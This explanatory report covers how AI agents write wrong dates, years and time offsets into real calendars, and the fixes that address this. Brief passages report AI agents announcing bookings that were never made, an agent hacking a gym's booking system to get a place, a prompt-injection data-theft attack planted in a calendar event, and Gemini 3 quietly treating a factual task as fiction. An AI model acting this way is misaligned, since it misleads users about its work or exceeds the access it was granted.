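# When AI agents misread dates, times and surroundings while acting on real accounts, and the checks that catch it

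## What an agent sees when it acts on a real account

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Many agents can now write to people's own accounts. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* explains that the Gemini app can add events to a user's calendar on request, including events it finds in an email. *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported in July that Google's AI search could add events too. By November, Gemini could suggest a time inside a work chat, identify the attendees and schedule the meeting in one click, according to GadgetBond's *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini* (2026). Some errors these agents make have little to do with skill at using a calendar. An agent may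 do everything else correctly but have the wrong year, mistake a past appointment for an upcoming one, or work in the wrong calendar.

In *Calendar Booking Issue*, a customer of Vapi, a company whose software runs telephone agents, reports that their agent saved a booking in Google Calendar under the wrong year. The post includes the stored entry, which starts at 2023-10-05T10:00:00-04:00 and ends half an hour later. The post has no date, but the customer calls this "two years in the past", which puts the booking in 2025. The rest of the entry is in order, including the offset of four hours behind universal time, which is correct for its America/New_York time zone in early October. The customer checked the agent's instructions and found nothing that would override the current year, but looking for an override would not show whether the agent had been given the current year at all.

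Other users describe the same problem. In *Current Date and Time Error* (2025), a developer asked an assistant for the date on 23 June 2025, got one in 2023, and found that all its appointments were in 2023 too. In *GoHighLevel* (2025), named after a customer-management product for small businesses, the agent couldn't book anything because it searched for free slots at times already past and found none. In *AI Agente or Google Calendar gives wrong dates*, Vallk was building an AI receptionist for a dental clinic early in 2026, and some of the appointments it offered when Vallk chatted with it were in 2024. These anecdotes show that such errors happen but not how often, because people write to a support forum when something has broken, and nobody in these threads counted the bookings that went right.

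### One turn of the loop

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 someone types to an office agent: "Book half an hour with Dana tomorrow at ten."

The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model gets for this step. The developer's standing instructions usually come first. They cover what the agent is for, how it should address people, and what it must leave alone. Alongside them, the software includes a description of each available tool and the fields it takes. Here, one tool lists events and another creates them. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, the software adds those too, which might include a line from August with Dana's email address. The user's message follows.

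The model produces more text from this. When the text is a tool call, it names a tool and gives a title, Dana's address, a start of 2026-10-08T10:00:00 and an end thirty minutes later. Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* uses a similar tool, `create_calendar_event`, as its teaching example. The tool call alone doesn't change the calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, performs the operation. The calendar service returns the stored entry or an error, the software appends that to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text and may call another tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle, which repeats until the task is finished.

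At the end, the model writes a reply such as "Done, you're meeting Dana tomorrow at ten." This reply is generated text, like everything before it, and can be false. One user reported in *Google calendar tool issues* that the agent checked the wrong date and then announced a booking, although no event or invitation existed.

Neither the user's message, which has only "tomorrow", nor Dana's address gives the year, and the instructions include it only if the developer's software put it there. A language model has no clock, and its training ended months or years before the conversation, so it can get the current time only from text that the developer, the user or a tool adds to its context. The start field still takes a full timestamp with a four-digit year, and a model without that information will fill in a likely year, often one from the period its training text covers. A caller in *webhook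 is receving a back date for the following tascript* asked for the 25th of April, and the model made up the rest of the timestamp, producing 2023-04-25T09:00:00 in the tool call.

An agent also needs a date to read a calendar. Google's *MCP Reference* documents the calendar tools that Google offers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. One of them, `list_events`, is meant for questions such as what is on the calendar tomorrow, but its sample call gives the start and end as full timestamps. In a simple agent, the model has to turn "tomorrow" into those two timestamps before the calendar can return anything.

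Whether an agent is given the current date can depend on how the user reaches it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and phone apps put the current date into the instructions at the start of every conversation, but updates to those instructions do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside developers use the models. A person who asks Claude for the date on a phone and gets the right answer may reasonably expect the clinic's booking agent to have it too, but that depends on whether the clinic's developer thought to provide it.

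*A date problem on my Google Calendar workflow* (2025) is a thread on the forum of n8n, a tool for linking applications into automated workflows. It describes an agent that handled "17 September 2025" correctly but put "next Wednesday at 15:00" in 2024. The owner had already instructed the agent always to use the current system year, but it is easy to miss that this instruction doesn't supply the year. Another forum member suggested generating the time before the model runs and putting it at the top of the prompt, and the owner replied with delight.

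### Misread context and its three kinds

An agent has misread its context when it acts on a wrong belief about the time, the records or its surroundings. "Belief" here means any assumption reflected in the agent's output. An agent that writes 2023 into a booking believes, in this sense, that it is 2023, whatever happens inside the model. The definition requires an action because a wrong belief does no harm unless it affects a tool call or a piece of advice. An agent that edits the live customer database because it mistakes it for a test copy has also misread its context.

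Such errors fall into three kinds, according to where the correct information got lost.

The agent may lack information it needs, and the remedy is to supply it. This is a fairly safe diagnosis for the calendar example, the booking for next Wednesday, because supplying the time apparently fixed it. The missing information can also be something other than the date. A forum member who answered Vallk pointed out that the receptionist's calendar tool lists events, which are the busy times, so it returns next to nothing for an empty calendar. The agent had no list of free slots and made some up. Missing information doesn't always lead to a wrong action. In *Cursor Slack Background Agent thinks its 2024* (2025), a coding agent that seemed to have no date in its context hesitated when its user asked it to update the year in a licence file.

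An agent may instead have the information it needs and misinterpret it. In *AI checking & booking for wrong date with GHL tools*, foreign-sapphire (2025) described a caller who wanted noon on Monday, 26 May. The agent promised to check the coming Monday, then checked and booked noon on Saturday, 24 May. It had the year right, so its context probably included some information about the date, and the error arose in matching the weekday to a date. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act without waiting for a request, documents a similar failure in the model Qwen3-32B. Vallk's receptionist also misread information it had. When asked for another time, it sometimes offered the times of existing events as if they were free. Supplying the same facts again will not help much in these cases. It makes more sense to give the model a finished result, such as the date of the coming Monday, so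 that it doesn't have to work it out.

In the remaining kind of error, the model has the information and interprets it correctly but does not use it. This kind has the best evidence of the three. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a stored booking for a medical check-up on 6 May and had a user return on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. One model noted in its reasoning that 6 May had passed, then told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow. Of 346 answers given after the appointment date with visible reasoning, 116 treated the appointment as upcoming even though the reasoning stated that the date had passed. The episodes were synthetic and in Chinese, two of the four models produced nearly all of the 116, and the agents were giving advice, so the figure does not carry over to calendar entries in general. The results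 do show that a model can reason correctly about a date and still act wrongly, so a safeguard against this kind of error has to examine the action itself.

The three can look identical from the outside, since each may leave the same wrong entry in the calendar. Telling them apart requires the text that the model received. In June 2026 a user of Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, asked the agent for the date and got Sunday, 14 June 2025. In the resulting thread, *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026), the user blamed Cursor for inserting the wrong year. A reply from Cursor's side said that the inserted date was correct and that the model sometimes falls back on its training year. It reasoned that because 14 June was a Sunday in 2026 but a Saturday in 2025, the agent must have taken "Sunday" from a correct date and the year from somewhere else. The inference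 is reasonable, but a log of the context would have settled the question. If the reply is right, a developer who tried to fix the date line would have been changing something that already worked.

The cause of the GoHighLevel failure is unknown because there is no such log. The owner had started the prompt with a line that was supposed to expand into the current time in Auckland. The agent still failed on "Tomorrow, 10AM", although it handled exact dates. The line may not have expanded, leaving the model without the current time, or it may have expanded and the model still got "tomorrow" wrong.

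*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents on business software, sorts such errors differently, with separate categories for confusion over time, losing track of what has already happened, and guessing a default without checking. These categories describe the content of the mistake, which is useful for counting. But the 2023 booking would fit under both confusion over time and guessed defaults, and a developer couldn't tell from either label what to change.

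### Failures that resemble it

An agent with an accurate picture of the date and the account can still do the wrong thing in a calendar, because attackers can plant instructions in the material it reads. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), researchers demonstrated a data-theft attack that used a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, against an agent that also had a tool for running code. A better clock would not prevent such an attack, because the agent already has the right time and is following the attacker's instructions.

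It also wouldn't help with an agent that oversteps. Amprazis (2026), in *Ζήτησε από AI Agent να του κλείσει ραντεβού στο γυμναστήριο*, reported from Australia on an agent supposed to book a place at a gym that hacked the booking system to get one.

Sometimes the user's request is at fault. "Move my call with Sam to Thursday" is ambiguous if the user has two calls with Sam, and an agent that picks one is guessing. Other requests are clear but impossible, such as asking at five in the afternoon for a table "this morning", and the agent should point out the mistake. *PACE* (2026), a project on hidden conflicts in user requests, has a rule for building its test cases: resolve a phrase such as "this morning" against a reference date first, and treat the case as invalid if the booking then falls in the past. An agent with the wrong date cannot tell possible requests from impossible ones, so it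 may reject a sound request as already past or accept a request for a time that has passed.

### Reading and writing

Some tool calls only read information, while others, called write actions, change something outside the conversation. *Structured but Silent* (2026), a study of what language models represent internally about the demands of a task, makes this distinction for calendars. It counts current availability, the latest room schedule and live conflicts as outside state, which the agent has to look up. Write actions include creating or rescheduling an event, sending an invitation and setting a reminder.

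An agent that reads the wrong dates leaves the calendar unchanged, and its next query can be correct, though the error can still do harm. The agent that searched for slots in the past found nothing free, and a business may lose a customer that way. A wrong entry stays in the calendar until someone removes it, and if it has guests, the calendar may send them invitations. They may then decline something else, book a train or arrange for someone to pick up the children. People do act on what agents send. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to an event in San Francisco that a group of agents had organised after weeks of emailing venues. An agent can delete a wrong entry a minute later, and a cancellation may follow, but it cannot take back an invitation that a guest has already read.

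The labels that developers attach to tools only partly describe the effects of using them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can carry hints that it is read-only, that its changes are destructive, or that repeating the same call is safe. An unlabelled tool is assumed to make changes that may be destructive, and to risk further damage if the call is repeated. Software can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The protocol's blog advises developers to mark tools that only add things as non-destructive, which would include a tool that creates calendar events. But creating an event on the wrong day can also send someone an invitation for that day. If the agent misses the first result and calls the tool again, it may create two events and send two invitations.

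How soon anyone notices the mistake depends on how wrong the entry is. An appointment entered for October 2023 does not appear in this week's calendar, so the slot looks free and the owner may not learn of the mistake until the customer arrives. The noon appointment on Saturday, 24 May was only two days off, with the right year and hour, so someone glancing at it could easily have thought it was correct.

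## How an agent learns today's date, and why it gets it wrong

### What a model assumes when nobody supplies the date

A language model's training text ends at a certain date, called the training cutoff. The developer releases the model months later, and people may use it for a year or more after that, so even a guess at today's date that matched the cutoff exactly would be out of date. Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces Google's prompting advice for Gemini 3 Flash, which includes a line giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. For someone using that model in October 2026, the cutoff is 21 months ago.

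Many models guess a year even earlier than their cutoff. The likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends. At the end of 2023, the web held two years of articles looking back on 2021, but only a few weeks of material about November 2023. Training data collected then would contain much less about the last months before the cutoff than about earlier years.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests which year a model treats as the present by giving it openings such as "In 2019 there" and checking which next word is most likely. If "was" or "were" is more likely than "is", "are" or "will", the model treats 2019 as past; otherwise, it treats 2019 as present or future. The first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely counts as the model's current year. The paper tested 13 base models,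 which have not yet been trained on example conversations (fine-tuned) to act as assistants. The model's current year was earlier than its cutoff year in eight cases, by one year in six and by two years in two. It matched the cutoff year in four cases and was a year late in one.

The same researchers also looked at the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of models trained first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. Counts of the phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb in each tense pointed to 2020 in the first collection and 2024 in the second. The years assumed by the two models they tested also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second. This suggests that the assumed year follows the training text, though it doesn't prove that thin coverage makes the guesses early.

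The year an assistant gives when asked directly depends heavily on the dates in its fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 gave widely scattered years in response to ten phrasings of the question, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning, all ten phrasings produced 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every four-digit number in the fine-tuning examples, the resulting model gave the current year as 2223.

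Commercial models also give different answers about the current year. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, ten models chose the year from a list. Five chose 2024, including Gemini 3 Flash, and the others split between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's o3 and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro cited system timestamps from March 2026, so they had apparently received a date that other models lacked. The poll is a rough measurement because it had only one round and a fixed list of answers.

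A model may not even assume the same year every time. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered "Yes" to the question in its title. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The model seems to have picked a December when Obama was president, and to have fitted the date to the subject in the same way when asked about mammoths and about slavery in Alabama. If other requests work this way, the year an agent assumes could depend on what the user asks about.

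### A date line in the instructions

The simplest remedy is for the software to add a line such as "Today is Wednesday, 7 October 2026" to the model's instructions. This adds about a dozen tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (2025) describes a developer's test of this remedy. Without a date, Gemini answered through the API that it had no clock and could not know what day it was. When the script added the current time to the instructions, Gemini correctly gave the date as Friday, 6 June 2025.

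Developers can't assume that the provider will add the date to the prompt. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, other users told a developer that the Gemini API does not seem to supply it. Anthropic adds it only in its own apps. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, developers object that OpenAI inserts a date into their API prompts. The input to a test that should be identical every time then changes from one day to the next. A developer who moves an agent from one provider to another may lose the date without noticing.

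A similar dispute arose over Cursor, the programming tool. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, from May 2025, a user complained that the agent kept adding "2024" to its web searches, and found that stating the date helped. A reply said the behaviour was expected because the prompt contained no date, and warned that adding one could cause trouble if the prompt or attached files contained other dates. By June 2026, Cursor was inserting the date anyway.

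A date line can also be wrong if it isn't kept up to date. Google's advice includes the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year", and Tabbit notes that the application should replace the year when it runs. If a developer pastes the sentence in unchanged, the agent will have the wrong year from January 1, 2027. A subtler mistake is to compute the date when the server starts and reuse it for every later conversation. The agent passes its tests on the first day, then falls one more day behind each day until someone restarts the server.

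Long conversations cause the same problem even when the software computes the date correctly at the start of each one. Suppose a user opens a chat on Wednesday 7 October, leaves it open, and on Friday types "book Dana tomorrow at ten". If the date line still says Wednesday, the agent will book Thursday, which has already passed. Updating the date line before every run of the model prevents this.

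Many servers keep universal time, which adds another error. At half past eight on Wednesday evening in New York, it is half past midnight on Thursday in universal time. If the server writes its own date into the prompt, the agent will take today to be Thursday and "tomorrow" to be Friday. In October this happens every evening from eight until midnight, so a developer who tests only during office hours will never see it. In Auckland, thirteen hours ahead of universal time in October, the server's date is a day behind from midnight until one in the afternoon. The software should compute the date in the user's time zone and include the zone's name, which the agent will need to create a calendar entry from the request.

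It should also include the weekday. A user who replied to the question about the Gemini API had asked several Gemini models for the weekdays of a list of dates from the current year, and many of the answers were wrong.

### Clock tools and message timestamps

A developer can give the agent a tool that returns the time instead of writing the time into the prompt. The time is then correct at the moment of the call, but the tool's description takes up some of the context, and each call takes another turn of the loop. One person who replied to the Cursor complaint suggested this and pointed to ready-made tools that work through the Model Context Protocol.

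A clock tool only helps if the model calls it, and a model that assumes the year is 2024 may not. Software can force a clock reading at the start of each task, but that reading becomes outdated during a long task. Researchers have also found agents that read the clock and then ignored the result.

Tools may explain why the same model can have the correct date in one product but not in another. According to a user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's web app but was a year behind in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A reply attributed the difference to the app's tools, which could let the model search for the date or get it some other way.

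Timestamps on messages reach the model whether or not it chooses to check the date. The software writes the time of arrival next to each user message and, ideally, each tool result. In the example with Dana, the model would see one message from Wednesday and another from Friday. Each stamp adds only a few tokens, so the total grows with the conversation but stays small. Stamps can also be cheaper than a date line that includes the minute, because some providers charge less when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. A date line at the top breaks that match whenever the minute changes, while old stamps stay the same and preserve it.

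A timestamp records when a message arrived, which may be long before the agent acts on it. If someone gives an instruction at nine and the agent works on it until the afternoon, the latest timestamp in its context is still nine unless the tool results have timestamps too. The context also fills up with different times, and the model must pick the right one.

Scheduled agents have a different problem because they start work without a user's message. In *Your Scheduled Agent Has Four Clocks*, Pan distinguishes the time at which a job should start, the clock of the machine that runs it, the time the model assumes, and the clock of the service that carries out the action. These are usually close enough not to cause trouble, but a job due at 09:00 can start at 09:04 if the system is busy, and near midnight a much shorter delay can change the date. In one of Pan's examples, a job starts at 23:59:30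 to post the day's summary. The first call to the model fails, the software retries at 00:00:15, and the summary is posted under the next day's date.

Pan's cases are illustrations rather than records of actual incidents. Every clock in the example may be right, but the reference time is wrong. This is the moment that counts as "now" when the software or the model interprets an instruction. "Today's summary" refers to the day the job was scheduled for, so the software has to pass along that date as well as the current time. A clock tool alone would make this error more likely, because at 00:00:15 it would correctly return the new day.

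### When the model rejects the date

So far the trouble has been a missing or wrong date. Some models have had the right date and rejected it.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it a day early. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Karpathy's account. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it replied that he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He showed it articles and images from that year, and it accused him of faking them with generative AI. It pointed to supposed signs that genuine Wikipedia entries were machine-written. When he gave it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof that they were AI-generated too.

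Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, the model searched the web and replied that he had been right.

The model received both kinds of evidence through its context, but from different sources. A user can make up an article, while a search result comes from a tool the model itself called. Some suspicion of users is reasonable, since van Adrichem and colleagues point out that an attacker can manipulate the apparent year to trigger hidden behaviour in a model. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with a "stale system prompt". If its standing instructions contained an old date, the model was weighing his claim against that date, but his account doesn't confirm this.

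A model can get the date wrong even when its prompt gives it correctly. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that the model's instructions correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. When asked to edit a factual piece about recent events, Gemini 3 decided in its reasoning to "treat this as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also assumed that GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was made up. According to Mowshowitz's review, the edits gave no hint of this reasoning. The review also mentions a Cursor user who often saw Gemini doubt that it was November 2025 and sometimes doubt its own search results, so a search tool doesn't always settle the matter as it did for Karpathy.

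Gemini 2.5 behaved this way before Gemini 3 did. In the thread about Gemini 2.5, a user shared a picture from a security camera, and the model replied that the picture's year was wrong. The user played along, and the model ended up responding as if the date were April 2024 and the user were sending it information from 2025.

The reports continued into 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user showed Gemini a log dated 2026, and it mistook the date for a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent offered to add references to a website and invented the links. The user connected this with the agent's explanation that 2026 was in the future. Neither report shows that the model had been given the current date, so the errors may have come from missing information.

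Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* studied this behaviour, calling it "date confusion". The researchers used 800 prompts that asked models to summarise documents dated 2026, and had another model flag each response that expressed doubt about the year. Gemini 3 Flash and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed the trait. Blair had suspected that Google trained Gemini too much on tests, making it prone to mistake any situation for a test. DeepMind's experiments address the narrower question of how the trait passes from one model to another.

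The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. The doubt persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from models outside the Gemini family. Most of the effect came from 734 prompts for which at least one of the compared answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts alone was enough to produce the doubt, and replacing them was enough to remove it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the doubt also fits the rest of Gemini's answers. A developer who wants to remove the doubt would do better to train on good answers about dates than to delete the bad ones.

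These results don't show whether Google has since trained this doubt out of newer models. The problem also may not be specific to Google's models. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test and found the same disbelief in Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen.

### What a supplied date cures

Putting the correct date in an agent's instructions is usually enough for it to get the year right, though this is less reliable in some small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is" and a year into the instructions, then asked the model for the year, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model fine-tuned on such lines answered correctly 94.6% of the time, against 50.7% for a version that was not. Three Qwen3.5 models were right every time. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 98.6%, but the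 27-billion version scored only 29.6%. The test is harder than office work, because most of those years are decades away from any plausible current date, while a booking agent only has to handle a date a year or two after its training cutoff.

The date line had much less effect on the year implied by verb tense. In the OLMo 2 model that was trained with such lines, the implied year matched the supplied year in only 1.7% of cases, and the best of the other models reached 53.3%. A model can therefore state the year correctly and still write about events as if it were an earlier year. The researchers did not test bookings, so it is unknown how often this leads to a wrong calendar entry.

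If the date line is wrong, a model that follows it more reliably will still copy the error into the calendar. Frozen dates, dates in universal time and late jobs are faults in the surrounding software, so the developer has to fix them there.

Disbelief is harder to fix, since Blair's model had the correct date and explained it away. Besides the reminder of the year, Google's advice tells the model to follow the supplied time when it writes search queries, but Tabbit's copy gives no figures on how well this works. The danger for calendars may be smaller than the model's reasoning suggests, because none of these reports of disbelief involves a wrong booking, and an agent that treats 2026 as fiction in its reasoning can still enter 2026 in the start field. The risk is greater when an agent can change existing records, because one that mistakes a 2026 date for a bug, as Gemini did with the log,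 might "correct" it.

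## Turning "next Tuesday at three" into a calendar entry

Even with the correct current date, an agent must make several conversions before it can write a calendar entry. Suppose a user in New York types "Book a call with Dana next Tuesday at 3 pm" at 21:30 on Friday 30 October 2026. The agent has to turn "next Tuesday" into a calendar date, add the hour, determine the time zone, and send the calendar service a value that identifies one moment. The correct entry is Tuesday 3 November 2026 at 15:00 New York time, which is 20:00 in universal time (UTC).

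US clocks go back an hour on Sunday 1 November, between the request and the call. New York is four hours behind UTC at the time of the request and five hours behind at the time of the call, so an agent can get the day right and still schedule the call an hour off.

### From the phrase to a date

Ordinary code can find the date by numbering the weekdays from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, subtracting today's number from the wanted day's, and taking the remainder after division by seven. For Tuesday (1) from Friday (4), the difference is −3 and the remainder is 4, so the code adds four days to 30 October and gets 3 November. If the remainder is zero, today is already a Tuesday and the code has to add seven days.

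Choosing the nearest coming Tuesday can put the entry in the wrong week, because people use "next Tuesday" differently. Some people call the nearest one "this Tuesday" and use "next Tuesday" for the one after it. Others mean the Tuesday of next week. If the user writes on Friday 30 October, the first reading gives 10 November and the second gives 3 November. Most people would settle on 3 November, which is also the nearest Tuesday. If the user writes on Monday 2 November, both readings give 10 November. Hardly anyone calls the following day "next Tuesday", so choosing the nearest Tuesday can make the entry a week early.

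*PACE* bases its test cases on the most natural reading of a date phrase for an ordinary user speaking on the reference date, which leaves the hard cases to judgement. If a phrase lands in the past, its rules suggest writing out the full date instead. An office agent can also write out the full date in its reply. "Tuesday 3 November" is unambiguous, and a user who meant the 10th has a chance to object.

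*MemFuse* (2026), a memory system that combines observations from several sources to answer questions, interprets a weekday without a date as the most recent one. If someone asks it on Friday 30 October what happened on Tuesday, it should look at 27 October. That is sensible for questions about the past, but reusing the routine for bookings would put Dana's call three days before the request. Its instructions also tell the model to report low confidence when it can't determine the date, so that it doesn't present an invented one as certain.

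### When the model does the counting

Many agents leave the calendar arithmetic to the model. In *Claude Wrote the Wrong Weekday on All 5 Dates*, by DavidAI311, a job applicant describes having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, draft an email offering five possible interview times. The applicant sent it with all five weekdays wrong, and the recruiter replied that 2 June was a Tuesday, not a Monday.

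The post explains this by comparing the model to a seven-sided die, with each weekday about equally likely. The one error it describes in full suggests that the model may instead have used the wrong year's calendar. 2 June was a Monday in 2025 and a Tuesday in 2026. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so each date falls one weekday later than it did the year before. A model that used the 2025 calendar for 2026 dates would get all five wrong, each by one day. The post also cites a complaint that Claude's weekdays are "consistently off by one day", which fits a wrong year better than random guessing. The post doesn't list the other four dates, so this explanation remains a guess.

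Small experiments also show that language models do better than chance at working out weekdays. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 49 prompts asking which day comes one to seven days after a given weekday. A Llama model got 86% right, a Qwen model 77% and a Mistral model 59%, where guessing would give about 14%. The test compared only the scores each model gave to the seven day names, so no model could fail by answering with something else. Even the Llama model got about one answer in seven wrong, which is far too many for a booking system.

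Finding the weekday of an arbitrary date is harder. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) rates counting days within a month as easy, counting across a month end or a leap day as medium, and naming the weekday of a date such as 15 August 2027 as hard. Finding the date of Dana's call means counting across a month end. If the agent's instructions give the current date without the weekday, the model must also work out that 30 October 2026 is a Friday, which is a hard question on this scale.

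The same paper provides three tools for such questions. One adds days to a date, one counts the days between two dates, and one returns the weekday of a date. An agent could use them to confirm that 30 October is a Friday and that four days later is 3 November, but the model would still have to decide to add four days.

A developer can resolve the phrase in code first, so that the model doesn't have to. A reply in *Issues with Google Calendar Agent* recommends this to the owner of a Karachi booking agent that handled "17 Sep 2025" correctly but sometimes booked "tomorrow" on the wrong date. The sample code recognises only "today", "tomorrow" and "day after tomorrow", so it would not resolve "next Tuesday".

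The Karachi agent may not have had the date at all, although the reply assumes that it did and miscalculated. The owner's published settings compute the local date, but the instructions to the model mostly refer to it by its field name, and the one place that seems meant to insert the value may not do so.

### From local time to a stored moment

Once the agent has "3 November 2026, 3 pm", it must specify where it is 3 pm. Most calendar services accept timestamps in the format defined by the internet standard RFC 3339. In this format, Dana's call starts at `2026-11-03T15:00:00-05:00`. The letter T separates the date from the time, and the last part is the UTC offset, the difference between local time and UTC at that moment. Adding five hours to 15:00 gives 20:00 UTC, so the same moment can also be written as `2026-11-03T20:00:00Z`, where Z stands for UTC. RFC 3339 requires an offset or a Z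 because 15:00 alone could be 3 pm anywhere in the world.

An offset is correct only for a particular moment. A time-zone name such as `America/New_York` refers to an entry in a public database that records when New York's clocks change and by how much. Software can use the name and a date to look up the offset, which is -04:00 on 30 October and -05:00 on 3 November. When a government changes its clock rules, updating the database changes the result, but an offset typed into a prompt stays the same.

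RFC 5545, the standard for the iCalendar format that calendar programs use to exchange events, identifies time zones by name. In this format, the start of the call is `DTSTART;TZID=America/New_York:20261103T150000`. The standard also allows a UTC time, marked with a Z, and a "floating" time with no zone, so 3 pm means 3 pm wherever the reader is. A floating time suits a daily reminder to take a pill but not a call between two cities. The standard doesn't allow an offset such as -05:00 in these values.

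Google Calendar accepts both approaches, according to its developer documentation. The `dateTime` field takes an RFC 3339 timestamp, which must include an offset unless the separate `timeZone` field names a time zone. An agent can send `2026-11-03T15:00:00` with `America/New_York` and let Google's software work out the offset. This is the safer design for most bookings because the model doesn't have to account for upcoming clock changes.

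The description of the Karachi agent's booking tool instead requires the model to write every time with the offset +05:00. That works there because Pakistan doesn't currently change its clocks. If a developer in New York copied the design in summer, with -04:00 in the tool's description, the agent would book appointments correctly until someone asked for one after the clocks go back on 1 November, which it would book an hour early.

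### Three wrong entries

Small differences in the agent's assumptions produce very different errors for Dana's call:

| What the agent did | Start time it wrote | What the calendar shows in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Made every conversion correctly | `2026-11-03T15:00:00-05:00` | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 15:00 |
| Assumed the year was 2025 | `2025-11-04T15:00:00-05:00` | Tuesday 4 November 2025, 15:00 |
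| Found the right day but wrote 2025 | `2025-11-03T15:00:00-05:00` | Monday 3 November 2025, 15:00 |
| Kept the offset from the day of the request | `2026-11-03T15:00:00-04:00` | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 14:00 |

An agent that assumes the year is 2025 counts from Thursday 30 October 2025 and creates an entry for Tuesday 4 November. The entry is dated 360 days before the request, but 4 November 2025 is a Tuesday and the offset is correct for New York on that date. Code that compares the date with the weekday would therefore accept the entry, but a rule against bookings in the past would reject it.

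The Monday entry comes from an agent that counts correctly from 2026 and then writes the wrong year. Repairing a bad booking can cause the opposite mistake. If a developer's code takes the entry for 4 November 2025 and changes only the year, the result is 4 November 2026, a Wednesday. The code has to resolve "next Tuesday" again from the correct date.

The entry with the old offset is the hardest to notice, because its year, day and weekday are right and it is in the future. But 15:00 at UTC-4 is 19:00 UTC, which is 14:00 in New York after the clocks go back. The user will join the call an hour early unless someone checks the entry first.

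The clock change also affects requests for a length of time. Four days after 21:30 on Friday is 21:30 on Tuesday, but 96 hours after it is 20:30, because the clocks go back an hour over the weekend. A person who says "in four days" almost certainly wants the same time on the clock, so code that converts days into hours will set the entry an hour early.

This booking would still be correct if the agent took the date from a server that runs on UTC. In UTC it is already Saturday when the user writes, but "next Tuesday" is still Tuesday 3 November. A request for "tomorrow", however, would be booked for Sunday instead of Saturday. A developer who tested the agent only with "next Tuesday" could easily conclude that it had the right date.

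### Matching what people say to the times on offer

Booking agents often have to choose from a list of free slots, which means timestamps must also be converted into everyday wording. In *Why LLMs get dates and times wrong (and how to fix it)*, Shutler (2026) says that Cronofy, a scheduling company he co-founded, moved this formatting from its agent's model to the company's own code. Users then saw times such as "Thursday at 11am", but the model received only UTC timestamps. When a user answered "Thursday at eleven", the model had to find the matching timestamp, and it often chose the wrong one.

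Shutler's team saw the model choose wrong days, and times that were several hours off, with no pattern. A plain time-zone mistake would have shifted every choice by the same number of hours. The team's fix was to return each slot twice, once as the UTC value the model had to submit and once as a local label close to what a person would say. For Dana's call, `2026-11-03T20:00:00Z` would appear beside "Tuesday 3 November, 3 pm". Shutler reports that this worked but gives no error rates, and his company sells scheduling software, so his account is better evidence of how the failure arises than of how much the fix helps.

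### Repeating events and all-day events

If a user asks for a call every Tuesday at three, RFC 5545 represents it as a first start time and a rule, `RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=TU`, from which calendar software works out the later dates. Google's documentation requires a time-zone name for repeating events, so that each call stays at 15:00 in New York. If an agent avoided this requirement by creating a separate entry for each week, all with the offset -05:00, the first 19 calls would be correct. But US clocks go forward on 14 March 2027, so from 16 March the calls would appear at 16:00.

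The time zone name also determines which city's local time the series follows. A guest in London normally sees the New York call at 20:00. British clocks go forward two weeks after American ones in 2027, so on 16 and 23 March the call moves to 19:00 in London. The change is correct, but the guest's agent may take it for a mistake and try to move the call back.

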